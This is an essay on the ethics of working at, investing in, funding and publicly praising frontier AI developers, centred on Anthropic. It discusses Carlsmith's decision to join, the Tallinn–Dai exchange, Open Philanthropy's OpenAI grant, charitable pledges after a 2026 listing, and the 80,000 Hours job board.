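In November 2025, Carlsmith published his reasons for joining Anthropic, and conceded much to the other side. He gives a double-digit probability that the kind of technology Anthropic is building will destroy humanity's future, and thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic will cause this or help to cause it. He thinks no developer has an adequate plan for superintelligence. The best plan he knows of is to get lucky or to have weaker AIs solve the problem in time, and he spent much of the previous year working on it. He doesn't think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence currently justify the risk. In his view, the only good reason to try to build it would be that someone else will do so anyway, and he would prefer governments and companies to make sure nobody does until they understand it far better.

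He took the job because he thought helping to write the document describing how Claude should behave might be the most useful thing he could do. He admits that this work may not address the main danger, which is that an AI will disobey even good instructions. But he thinks an obedient AI could also be dangerous if its instructions were bad.

He judges Anthropic to be net positive in expectation, though he is less sure than he would like to be. The company can study the most capable models, publish evidence of alarming behaviour, set standards for the industry and argue for regulation, and he thinks this outweighs its contribution to the race. He feels worse about the world when he imagines it without Anthropic, but adds that one must also imagine what its staff would be doing instead. He distrusts any argument that relies on the company accepting crippling commercial losses.

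Even so, whether Anthropic does more good than harm does not settle for him whether he should work there. In a footnote he explains that a new employee should, as a first approximation, expect to strengthen whatever the institution is already doing. If that is harmful, so is she, unless her own work pushes hard enough the other way. With invented numbers, suppose a company adds half a percentage point to the risk of extinction and a safety researcher makes everything it does one part in a thousand more effective. She then adds

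0.005 × 0.001 = 5 in a million

to the risk. If her research lowers the risk by 8 in a million when the company uses it, and otherwise does nothing, the job reduces the danger only if

*p* × 8 > 5

where *p* is the probability that the company uses it. She needs a probability above 62.5 percent. An engineer who does ordinary product work has nothing to set against the five.

The footnote leaves open whether it is permissible to help a harmful institution even when doing so does more good than harm. Carlsmith relies on a fairly strong intuition that it is, at least for some people he knows, and he names Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez among those at Anthropic whose work seems right to him. An intuition about people one knows and respects is weak evidence that what they do is permissible. But his more general point is sound, since a company can be harmful while a particular job there is not.

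He raises several worries about himself:

- Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who work on AI safety. This encourages groupthink, makes them less willing to criticise the company, and leaves the field exposed if the company goes wrong. He accepts that he is adding to the problem.
- His employer might restrict what he says. He agreed beforehand that Anthropic would approve only writing about his work there, and he would see it as a strong reason to leave if he could no longer write freely enough.
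- His shares could bias him. He intended to arrange his life so that he could comfortably leave or watch them lose their value.
- People might take his joining as an endorsement. He published his reasons partly to prevent this, and says he will neither defend everything the company does nor speak out each time he disagrees.

One reader thought that someone judging whether Claude was safe should not stand to lose a lot of money by concluding that it wasn't. Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real but that he would not casually turn down so much money, which he could donate or use for his family and future projects. He planned to accept the shares for now and keep reconsidering. His reply is candid, but it is the weakest part of his defence, because his value to everyone else depends partly on his willingness to say that the company should stop. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic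 should drop out of the race unilaterally, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

Another reader said the post read like a complete justification for not joining and accused Carlsmith of convoluted reasoning. Someone replied that he simply weighed the considerations differently, which is fair, since a person can take an objection seriously without finding it decisive. The critic then made a better point, that Carlsmith had ignored the option of working against the company, for example by lobbying for an international treaty. Carlsmith does discuss campaigning from outside, but he argues that the world also needs research on making AI safe, and that a company can promote restraint by publishing evidence of danger. These arguments show that inside work is useful, but not that a well-known philosopher would do less good as an advocate for a treaty. He declined to explain how he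 had compared the job with his own alternatives.

### Holly Elmore's argument

Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. According to *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*, an introduction to an interview with her, she responded "Sellout" to Carlsmith's announcement and called his post "grade A cope". The interviewer, who had felt some sympathy for Carlsmith's anguish, began to wonder whether this sympathy was too forgiving.

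Elmore has told effective altruists that they are deluded if they think they can influence AI companies' plans or values from within. She says many of them once thought of OpenAI as a friend and are now making the same mistake about Anthropic. She thinks they should be ashamed of their complicity and that only outside regulation can control the companies. She will not be friends with anyone who works for one, though she offers to help those who want to leave. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, she says people lack the courage to oppose AI companies because they are afraid of losing their standing among the technical elite.

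Another critic on the same forum adds that the companies co-opt the people they hire and bind them with confidentiality agreements. The critic also says Anthropic now employs so many effective altruists that the movement no longer examines the company properly.

These arguments are strongest against people who hope to change a company's strategy. A junior researcher may never take part in decisions about whether to release a model, and the history of OpenAI gives her good reason to doubt that a company's early values will survive commercial pressure. The arguments are weaker against someone whose work helps without changing anyone's mind. If the same researcher finds a reliable way to detect deception in AI models and publishes it, every developer can use it, whether or not she has any influence over its executives.

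Elmore's social strategy has drawbacks too. Someone who had given $30,000 to PauseAI, partly because of her writing, objected to her dismissing people like them. Staff who expect contempt from everyone outside the industry may also find it harder to leave. But pointing out that she is harsh doesn't answer her argument. If insiders have no influence, being friendly to them gives the companies a good reputation and gets nothing in return.

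### Evidence about influence

In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alexander Turner (2026) describes his campaign from inside the company against a contract that would let the Pentagon use Google's AI without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He lobbied Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and collected about 250 signatures on a petition in a day or two. He also wrote a 25-page proposal with alternative contract terms, which military-law experts praised. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, passed the proposal to senior policy staff, where it stalled. Google signed the contract, and Turner left the company.

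This is his own account, and he thinks he may have made the Pentagon hesitate. He also persuaded Dean to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic, which had refused to give up its restrictions. Still, he had access to some of the most powerful people in the company and lost on the main decision. Anthropic's refusal slightly supports the other side, since it suggests that leaders' values can survive a serious threat. But it is evidence about executives, not about researchers who hope to persuade them, and neither case concerned a decision to build a more dangerous model.

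To settle the dispute, one would need a fairly complete record of such arguments, including those in which staff objected on safety grounds and giving way would have lost the company serious money or time. The record should list who objected, what the company had planned, and whether any change lasted. Concessions that required little sacrifice shouldn't count for much, nor should changes that a regulator or journalist would have forced anyway.

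Even a short record could tell us a lot. Suppose Elmore's view predicts that staff win 2 percent of these disputes, while Carlsmith's defenders predict 20 percent. If staff lost all of 20 independent disputes, the result would be

0.98^20 / 0.8^20 ≈ 58

times as likely on Elmore's view. If they won three of the 20, the result would be about 32 times as likely on the defenders' view. The calculation works only if nobody has picked the cases. People who lose arguments may resign and publish essays, while those who win often keep their jobs and can't discuss what happened. Companies, for their part, prefer to publicise the times they listened. A developer that wants credit for listening to its staff could let an outside auditor see all the disputes.

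Critics would also have to show that outsiders do better. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned the public, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. That is far more attention than most researchers get by staying. But Sanders already wanted to regulate AI, and much of Coxon's authority came from having worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune notes that several researchers had publicly resigned from AI companies with similar warnings in earlier years, and the AI race continued despite them.

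Such a record could show whether staff are right to stay, but it would not refute Elmore's charge of complicity. An employee who knowingly helps a dangerous company is complicit in what it does, even if she wins every argument within the company.

### When harm reduction is a justification

Harm reduction can justify taking a job at a risky developer when the person has a specific way to reduce the danger and will probably get the chance to use it. A security engineer who protects models from theft meets this condition more easily than a recruit who hopes to change the chief executive's mind. Someone whose plan depends on persuasion needs allies, some power to delay or refuse, and a record of using that power. Anyone who relies on this justification should also withhold any help that their safety work doesn't require, and compare the job honestly with what they could do outside the company.

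The expected benefit should be large enough to allow for some bad luck and some self-deception. In the example above, a researcher who is 65 percent confident that the company will use her work can expect to do slightly more good than harm. If her salary and friendships have raised that estimate by even five points, the expected harm is greater than the benefit. She also has to keep reassessing the job, because the company may grow more reckless or stop listening to her.

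Even when all this goes well, the good she does usually outweighs her complicity without removing it. Lepora and Goodin hold that contributing to a wrong can be the right thing to do yet "still wrong in itself". Luban says something similar about Lösener, who narrowed the persecution but also helped write the laws used to carry it out. Although he saved some people, he was still complicit in what happened to the others.

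Work that gives the wrongdoer no help does not make a person complicit. If a researcher spends Monday publishing a safety method that does nothing for her employer's products or reputation, she has not contributed to its wrongs that day, so she has no contribution to outweigh. If on Tuesday she prepares a dangerous model for release so that she can keep her job, she is complicit in the release. The good she did on Monday may justify her staying, but she still owes something to the people the model puts at risk.

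## Investing in a developer, and taking money that comes from it

Someone who invests in a developer does none of its work, so her contribution depends on where her money goes. Some investments pay for computers and staff, while others only buy shares from another shareholder.

### Which money reaches the company

Founding capital reaches the company in full, when it has almost no other funding. In 2021 Anthropic announced that it would spend the $124 million from its first round on research that needed a lot of computing power, to develop large AI systems that people could understand and steer. An investor could not fund the work on understanding these systems without also funding their development.

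Money from later private rounds also goes to the company, and these rounds may be far larger than the first. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led Anthropic's second round, and the company listed Tallinn among the other investors. FTX put in about $500 million for non-voting shares, four times as much as the whole first round.

The November 2026 listing included both new shares and shares sold by existing holders. Early reports said it raised $81.3 billion, but the banks running the sale then used an option to take extra shares, which brought the final total to $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). About $91.6 billion of that went to the company and the rest to the existing holders. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of new shares privately. Before fees, Anthropic received about $117.6 billion in all, nearly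 950 times what it raised in its first round. Almost everyone who bought at the listing did send the company money, but a small buyer would have been very easy to replace. The shares sold at $83, above the $70 to $78 that the company first proposed (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*).

Someone who buys a share on the stock market now pays whoever is selling it. The company benefits only indirectly, because a higher share price lets it raise money and pay staff with fewer shares. One rough estimate posted online is that selling a tenth of Anthropic's shares over six months would lower the price by 8 percent, so each dollar of selling would take about 80 cents off the company's total value. Suppose buying has the same effect in reverse, and the company issues new shares worth 3 percent of its value each year. A $10,000 purchase then gains it

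$10,000 × 0.8 × 0.03 = $240

in a year. A customer who spends $10,000 on subscriptions gives the company the whole sum, less what it costs to serve her. If that cost is 60 percent, the company keeps $4,000. A heavy user who would never own the shares on principle may be helping it more than a small shareholder does.

A grant reaches the recipient in full too. The donor gets no shares for it, but she may get some influence.

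### Tallinn and Dai

Jaan Tallinn and Wei Dai both fear advanced AI and had the chance to invest in Anthropic's first funding round. Tallinn led the round, while Dai, a computer engineer who designed an early form of digital money, declined an invitation to invest. In 2025 they compared their reasons online.

Tallinn said that people often ask why he invests in a technology that worries him. He thought these critics usually assume, wrongly, that AI would arrive much later without his money. His policy, roughly, is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He was willing to improve it, but said that any improvement had to allow for three things:

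- Prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and without him venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start.
- The richer he is, the more he gives away.
- The world needs his giving more if AI advances quickly.

The last point makes AI shares a kind of insurance. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and AI shares will be worth $10 if progress is fast and $1 if it is slow. A dollar spent on safety does three times as much good if progress is fast. An ordinary investment worth $5.50 either way has the same average return, but does less good:

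AI shares: (0.5 × 10 × 3) + (0.5 × 1 × 1) = 15.5

Ordinary investment: (0.5 × 5.5 × 3) + (0.5 × 5.5 × 1) = 11

This works only if the investor can sell in time. Tallinn agreed that shares in start-ups are hard to sell, and that his policy does not work very well if very powerful AI is close. The insurance is also worth less when other donors hold the same shares, because they will all be rich in the same circumstances and each extra dollar will then do less good.

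Dai said he had declined to invest to avoid contributing to the risk of extinction. He didn't want to signal that another AI company was a good idea, or that Anthropic's leaders were likely to be careful enough. Anthropic had invited several people from AI safety circles, and he suspected that it wanted their implicit approval. He had considered whether the company wanted worried people to hold it to account, but as he remembered it, people like him would have invested through a pooled fund whose manager, not known for worrying about AI, would have held all the votes. Dai also wanted to avoid a stake that might bias what he thought and said about the company.

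Tallinn had granted that the criticism of his investing was fair from the standpoint of functional decision theory, citing Dai's refusal and the similar policies of Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn co-founded. Dai replied that he did not endorse this reading of his decision. He was confused about how to apply such theories and mostly relied on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. Tallinn apologised and explained that he used the term loosely, for thinking about policies instead of single acts. He thought that he and Dai plausibly belonged to the same group of decision-makers. Dai doubted this because people differ in their ethics, their attitudes to risk and their trust in others. He suspected that the right group for a typical human decision was tiny, basically copies of oneself in other universes.

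Dai may well be right about decision theory, but Tallinn's concession doesn't depend on it. A well-known investor influences others by example, and he should count that influence whatever decision theory he accepts.

Tallinn claimed to be replaceable, and thought Anthropic might even have got a better valuation without him. But he also thought its founders did not want venture capitalists' desire for profit to play a big part in their early strategy. If so, his money gave them something that venture capital could not, and other investors could not fully have replaced him. His investment may still have been good for everyone if it made the company more careful. He also thought it plausible, though unclear, that investors like him had helped the company recruit.

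Tallinn's defence has also changed in emphasis. When Semafor interviewed him in 2023, he talked mainly about steering the companies. He had not taken a seat on Anthropic's board, but had argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher at Open Philanthropy whom he trusted to represent his worries. He was disappointed that Anthropic and the other AI companies he had funded did not sign the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause. Anthropic replied that it did not sign petitions. By then Tallinn wanted governments to cap the computing power that companies could use to train new models. His 2025 defence depends only on profits and good grants, not on influence over the company. He may have had both reasons in 2021, but by his own account the plan to steer the companies failed.

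Dai is more doubtful about the grants. When asked whether he regretted missing a gain of about 350 times his money, he said he did not, because he found it hard to identify people or projects he could be confident wouldn't do more harm than good, and he had often regretted his past attempts to fund others. He thought his giving would have to be clearly beneficial to justify investing in Anthropic to pay for it. For Tallinn too, uncertainty about whether a grant will help or harm is a recurring problem. A huge return does not solve this, because having more money to give adds no benefit if the grants do no good.

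Tallinn does give the money away. Published grants that cover about half of his philanthropy rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, though Anthropic shares probably paid for little of this, because he could not easily sell them. To defend the investment, he has to show that his grants together do more good than whatever venture capitalists would have done with the same profits, by enough to outweigh any help he gave the company that they would not have given. It should be easy to show that the grants do more good, but the effect of the extra help is difficult to estimate. Dai's choice was safer for someone who trusted neither the company nor his own ability to spend the proceeds well.

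### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017), a grantmaker, recommended giving OpenAI $30 million over three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee the organisation's safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy thought the money itself would probably be useful, but based its case on the partnership. It expected the few leading AI organisations to strongly influence whether safety research flourished and how seriously people took it. It also thought that if very powerful AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research and careful study of future policy problems.

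The grant drew criticism almost at once. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, said it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He reasoned that if the money was too little to matter to OpenAI, OpenAI must have wanted the funder's public support. But the money was significant. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so its total spending was about $32 million. The grant's $10 million a year would have covered nearly a third of that.

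A defender who had reviewed the records and spoken to Karnofsky was later virtually certain that OpenAI would have started without the grant. The defender thought that, without it, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and set up its profit-making arm before 2019. Critics replied that a poorer OpenAI might have run fewer experiments or accepted worse terms from investors. OpenAI had other large funders, so the grant probably did not determine whether it succeeded, but it could still have sped up OpenAI's work somewhat.

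The effect of the board seat is even less clear. The same defender said Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns, but that it is hard to establish what difference any director makes. Another person recalled hearing that the grant had led to improvements that confidentiality agreements kept secret. Karnofsky later left the board, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic. In November 2023 the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days, and the directors most concerned about safety lost their seats.

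One critic took this as evidence that the grant had bought very little. A defender answered that Altman might well have stayed away, and then nobody would have called the influence underwhelming. The defender is right that a defeat in 2023 doesn't prove the grant was foolish in 2017. But Open Philanthropy had bought influence that others could take away, while OpenAI kept whatever it had built with the money. A funder who buys influence should therefore value it by how long it is likely to last and whether it would survive a dispute with the chief executive. The funder should also plan to publish what the influence achieved, because outsiders cannot weigh secret successes against the help the grant gave the developer.

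### Tainted money

Many people who receive money from a developer's staff or shareholders have never supported the company. A malaria charity, for instance, may receive a gift of shares.

Some money is tainted because it belongs to someone else. In 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding FTX's customers, who had a better claim to the stolen money than any charity he had given it to. Money from a developer is different, since its customers and investors paid willingly.

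Even so, people can owe something for benefits they receive from a wrong in which they had no part. Suppose a mining company bribes an inspector and diverts a polluted stream from one farm to the next. The first farmer knew nothing about it, but his harvest doubles while his neighbour's fails. Once he finds out, he seems to owe his neighbour some of the gain. If a developer wrongs people by endangering them, everyone alive has a claim of this kind. A charity that spends money from the developer on making AI safer, or on medical treatment for people who will never own its stock, is giving some of the gain back to them. A San Francisco opera house could less plausibly claim to be doing so. This argument bears more on how recipients should use the money than on whether they may take it.

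Apart from any effect on the donor's reputation, accepting the money can help the developer recruit and keep staff for its next model. Anthropic matches the shares its longer-serving employees pledge three to one, so an employee who pledges $1 million directs $4 million to charity. This may give people who want to do good a strong reason to join the company or stay there, and charities that court these donors strengthen that reason.

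Refusing the money seldom takes anything away from the developer. Employees can put their shares in donor-advised funds, accounts whose contents can go only to charity. If one charity turns down a gift from such a fund, the money may go to another or stay in the fund for years, since these funds have no annual payout requirement.

Dai objects to the fortunes themselves because he thinks that founders and early investors have increased the danger, and that letting them gain extra influence over the future would be unfair and a bad incentive. One reply was that they had invested under the existing rules and that governments could tax the largest gains more heavily. A charity can accept a founder's money and campaign for that tax without contradicting itself. A charity that let the founder decide which dangers it investigates would be harder to defend.

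### How much money there is

The sums from Anthropic alone are very large, though most of the money has not been transferred yet. The table uses figures from Canelakes, who took some from other news organisations.

| Source | Estimated value | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion, at $87.64 a share | The company owns the fund and has set no timetable for giving |
| Shares pledged by employees | $23 billion, at about $95 a share | Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
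| Company's match for those pledges | $53 billion, at about $95 a share | Depends on what employees give |
| Founders' pledge of 80 percent of their shares | $112 billion, at $83 a share | "Voluntary, revocable", and the founders may have to wait up to a year to sell |

Excluding the founders' pledge, the total was about $156 billion on the day of the listing and $144 billion four days later, because the share price had fallen. Americans gave $617 billion to all charities in 2025. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The employees' pledges alone are worth nearly three times that amount. It is uncertain how much of this money will pay for work on AI risk, and organisations working on global health and animal welfare also hope for a share. AsiaOne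 also quotes the philanthropy historian Benjamin Soskis, who thinks that few technology executives have managed to give away everything they intended to.

Because these gifts consist of shares, the recipients have a financial interest in the share price. If Anthropic delayed a dangerous model for six months and its shares fell by 10 percent, charities would lose about $14 billion. A pause could therefore reduce the budgets of people who campaign for one while expecting some of this money.

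### Conflicts of interest

The conflict is sharpest inside the company. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth about $232 billion. In an NPR report, law professor Roberto Tallarita warns that the stock price will react if they make safety decisions that are bad for business. One employee, who had made a binding pledge to give half of their shares to charity, wrote online that owning shares did not affect their decisions much and that directing the money to good ends was worth the risk. Such a pledge reduces the personal stake, but someone who cares about those charities still has a reason to want a high share price.

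Disclosure is the easiest remedy for a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Years later Karnofsky edited an online post to state that his wife owned significant equity in Anthropic. He declined to give the amount because he thought readers did not need it, and said he was not claiming that the conflict had no effect on his views. Readers who learn of a conflict know that they should discount what the person says, but not by how much. Disclosure also does not correct decisions the person has already made.

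A recusal rule requires people with a stake in a decision to leave it to colleagues who have none. A grantmaker who owns Anthropic shares, for example, could stay out of any decision about a group that wants to shut the company down. Recusal works well in an organisation where most people have no such ties, but badly if everyone on the committee owns the shares, is married to someone who does, or hopes for a grant from the same donors. Foundations should therefore recruit some people from outside AI circles before such a decision comes up.

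Divestment, or selling the shares, removes the stake but does not undo the original investment. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, took a partial step. A spokesperson said that in 2025 they had moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit so as not to profit personally, AsiaOne reports. The couple no longer stand to get richer from the company, but the nonprofit's budget still depends on Anthropic's value while it keeps the shares. The nonprofit could reduce that dependence by gradually selling them and buying a broad range of investments. This may be prudent anyway, since so much of the money for AI safety already depends on one company.

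Selling shares that carry votes can mean giving up influence over the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints four of Anthropic's seven directors, and NPR reports that all seven founders, together with a majority vote of the voting shareholders, could dissolve the trust. A worried shareholder whose vote might matter in a dispute over dissolving it has a reason to keep some shares, but someone with only ten shares does not.

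Recipients can protect themselves too. A charity can sell donated shares on the day it receives them, limit how much of its budget comes from people tied to any one company, and keep enough in reserve to continue operating if those donors stop giving. A group that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities should go further and refuse money from the Public Benefit Fund, because the company it is judging owns the fund. A gift from a former employee who has sold all her shares is much less of a problem.

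The founders' pledge creates a conflict of interest before any money is given. A charity can criticise a donor without losing money it has already received, but the $112 billion pledge is revocable, so charities hoping for a share have a reason to hold back criticism for years. The founders could remove much of this pressure by irrevocably transferring the shares to a foundation they do not control, as soon as the rules of the listing allow.

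## Praise, endorsement and job recommendations

A charity that keeps quiet about a donor's failings influences what people think of the company the money came from. So does a commentator who praises the company, even if she gives it no money and writes none of its code. Such praise can contribute to a wrong in several ways.

### How words contribute

Praise helps a company most directly by persuading people to join it, invest in it or trust it. If 20,000 engineers read an essay and it persuades one in 5,000 of them to join, the company gains four recruits. The recruits decide for themselves, but Gardner would still count the writer as an accomplice if the recruits helped the company do wrong.

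Praise can also make the enterprise seem legitimate, which weakens the demand for laws against it. In *Anthropic delenda est*, Elmore argues that Anthropic does the same harm as every company trying to build superintelligence, and a further harm of its own by popularising the idea that superintelligence can be built safely as long as Anthropic builds it.

A draft federal AI bill that reached the press in October 2026 shows how this might work. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought the bill would override so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill. A congressional aide who has heard for years that Anthropic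 is the responsible company may take its draft for the responsible position, and everyone who told her so has contributed a little to that impression. But the same reputation gives weight to the company's warnings about AI, which its harshest critics like to quote.

Mellema would add that praise can condone a wrong even if it has no effect. Suppose a guest at a private dinner toasts a developer for having the nerve to gamble with everyone's lives, and nobody ever acts on it. The toast shows contempt for people who never agreed to the gamble, which seems wrong, though much less wrong than helping the developer. A guest who toasts the company's testing team does not condone a wrong, because she is praising an effort to reduce the danger.

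Finally, a speaker can mislead people by what she leaves out. She might recommend a company without mentioning that she owns its shares, or call its staff careful without adding that she thinks nobody should be doing this work. In that case she is the principal in a wrong against her listeners, not just an accomplice. She has wronged them even if the company turns out to be harmless.

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accuses Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of being evasive in this way. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, written as So8res (2026), he describes a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Soares says Amodei changed the subject, and came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". If Amodei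 still believed anything like the 10 to 25 percent he gave in 2023, most viewers will have come away with a much lower number in mind than his.

### Better is not the same as safe

A commentator may praise something a company did, such as publishing an embarrassing test result. She may also say that the company is better than its rivals, or call it safe. These claims need different evidence. She can say that Anthropic has better safeguards than OpenAI after comparing the two, but to call Anthropic safe she has to know that its safeguards are good enough for what it is building.

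People easily mistake a claim that something is the safest option for an assurance that it is safe. Suppose a tourist asks a hotel clerk which of three local guides to hire for a climb, and the clerk truthfully answers that Anna is the safest. One in 50 of Anna's clients dies, compared with one in ten for the other two guides. The tourist assumes the clerk would have mentioned it if clients regularly died, so she hires Anna. She would have skipped the climb if she had known the risk.

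The tourist's assumption is reasonable, because silence is evidence when the speaker normally warns people. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the most careful AI company is careful enough or that it isn't. If a commentator would praise it as the most careful 90 percent of the time in either case, the praise should leave the reader at 50 percent. But suppose she believes that the commentator would add a warning two times out of three if the company were not careful enough. Praise without a warning should then raise her confidence to

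(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

If the commentator never gives such warnings, he has misled her without saying anything false.

What a commentator owes his readers when he praises one AI company over its rivals depends on what they are deciding. An engineer who will certainly work for one of three AI companies needs only the comparison. A legislator deciding whether anyone should build superintelligence needs to know whether the best company is good enough, as does a graduate who could just as easily work in another field. If the commentator foresees readers like the legislator or the graduate, he should say, next to the praise, whether he thinks the best company is good enough.

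Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that one can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". He calls Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

The company's own comparisons are less helpful. After Jacob Coxon resigned, a spokesperson said that Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" but also acknowledged "unprecedented risks", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Someone alarmed by Coxon's warning would want to know whether the safeguards will work, and a company can have the strongest safeguards in the industry without knowing whether they will.

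### The case for giving credit

If critics condemn a company as much for publishing a dangerous finding as for hiding it, the company gains no goodwill by publishing. Suppose publication would cost $10 million in lost sales, but the resulting praise would attract staff and customers worth $15 million. A company that cares only about money will publish if people give it credit, and otherwise it will keep quiet.

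However, praise gives a company an incentive to behave well only if it would lose the praise by behaving worse. If admirers would have given it $12 million worth of goodwill anyway, publishing brings in only $3 million more and still costs $10 million. Unconditional praise can therefore give a company as little incentive as unconditional criticism. This is a good reason to praise particular acts, since people who admire a company's general character tend to go on admiring it whatever it does.

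It is hard to show that praise has changed what an AI company does. Rivals produced scaling policies after Anthropic did, but they may have wanted to reassure customers or head off regulation. Better evidence would be an expensive precaution that a company took after outsiders offered credit for it and kept after people stopped paying attention, together with internal records showing that the credit mattered.

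To test whether publishing grades improves safety, an evaluator could grade ten safety practices at each company, publish the grades for five of them picked at random, and grade all ten again a year later. If the companies improved mainly on the published five, publicity would be the likely cause. If they also let the other five slip, publicity might only have shifted their effort from some practices to others.

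### The 80,000 Hours job board

Critics have long objected to the AI companies on 80,000 Hours' job board. An early critic complained that the board listed IT support at OpenAI and product management at Anthropic. In February 2024 an 80,000 Hours staff member defended such listings, writing that a job at a leading lab could be the best step for some readers even if the job had nothing to do with safety.

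That July, Raemon (2024), in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, asked the organisation to stop listing OpenAI. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on controlling superintelligence and, as far as Raemon could tell, had delivered far less. It had also made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it. Raemon accepted that some people might do good there, but thought they would need an explicit plan and unusual independence, and that a public job board cannot select for these.

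Conor Barnes, who runs the board, replied that he had lost confidence in OpenAI too, but that listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer. He had already cut OpenAI's listings to information security and direct safety work, which he thought worth doing even if the company was reckless.

Barnes is right that a job can be good when the employer isn't. But the board's tagline described its jobs as "Handpicked to help you tackle the world's most pressing problems with your career", and a graduate who reads that will reasonably assume somebody has vetted the employer. One participant in the debate suggested a separate list of employers that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse, but would have thought better of the existing board if a survey had found that fewer than a tenth of its users took a listing as an endorsement. Such a survey would be cheap, and more informative than further argument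 about what readers assume.

80,000 Hours reworded its warnings about OpenAI after the exchange. Another critic thought warnings might backfire, because readers would wonder how good a job must be if the job board listed it despite them.

Raemon and Barnes also disagreed about whether OpenAI's safety jobs deserved the name. Raemon put the chance that one advertised alignment post was really about making models more capable at 60 percent. Suppose a genuine alignment post does one unit of good and a mislabelled one does *h* units of harm. Listing it is worthwhile only if

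0.4 × 1 > 0.6 × *h*

which means that *h* must be less than two-thirds. If the chance of mislabelling were only 10 percent, *h* could be anything below 9. Barnes gave no figure, but he did not expect OpenAI's descriptions of its teams to be outright lies. He said he would reconsider a team if it published no relevant safety research within about a year or if its stated goal became less focused on safety. These are sensible tests. But given what happened to the promised computing power, he should also have asked people who had left the company whether the descriptions were accurate.

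Another objection was that the listing might do no good even if the job did, because anyone suited to safety work at OpenAI has already heard of the company. The listing would then mainly influence people who were hesitating, by showing that 80,000 Hours approved of the job. This doesn't follow, because a security engineer may know about OpenAI without knowing that it is hiring. Even so, 80,000 Hours is most responsible for the people who would not have applied without the listing.

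In a later exchange, Barnes said that the board's policy was not to list jobs at frontier companies that make models more capable. The board also would not list a harmful job in the hope that a reader would do less harm in it than someone else, which he considered too morally fraught to suggest to a stranger. Nor would it list a job that someone had to do badly to do good. These rules would have excluded George's post at the weapons laboratory. The career guide likewise rejects replaceability as an excuse for harmful work.

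This policy is defensible if the staff apply it strictly, but readers have to trust the staff's judgement of each job. 80,000 Hours discloses in a footnote to the guide that its largest funder was co-founded by Karnofsky, the husband of Anthropic's president. This disclosure should also appear beside every Anthropic listing, since many applicants will never open the guide.

Raemon also wanted OpenAI to have a way to regain good standing, but only by making sacrifices that a company merely trying to lure recruits would be very unlikely to make. Without that possibility, removing the listings would protect job-seekers but give OpenAI no reason to improve.

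### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic listed on the stock market, a group of its critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. According to the signatories, Anthropic warns that recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better AI) "could concentrate power and escape human control, yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and call on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power".

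According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reported that about 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Holly Elmore also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. So did Christopher Kutz and Jeff McMahan, whose views on complicity and intention bear on Anthropic's supporters.

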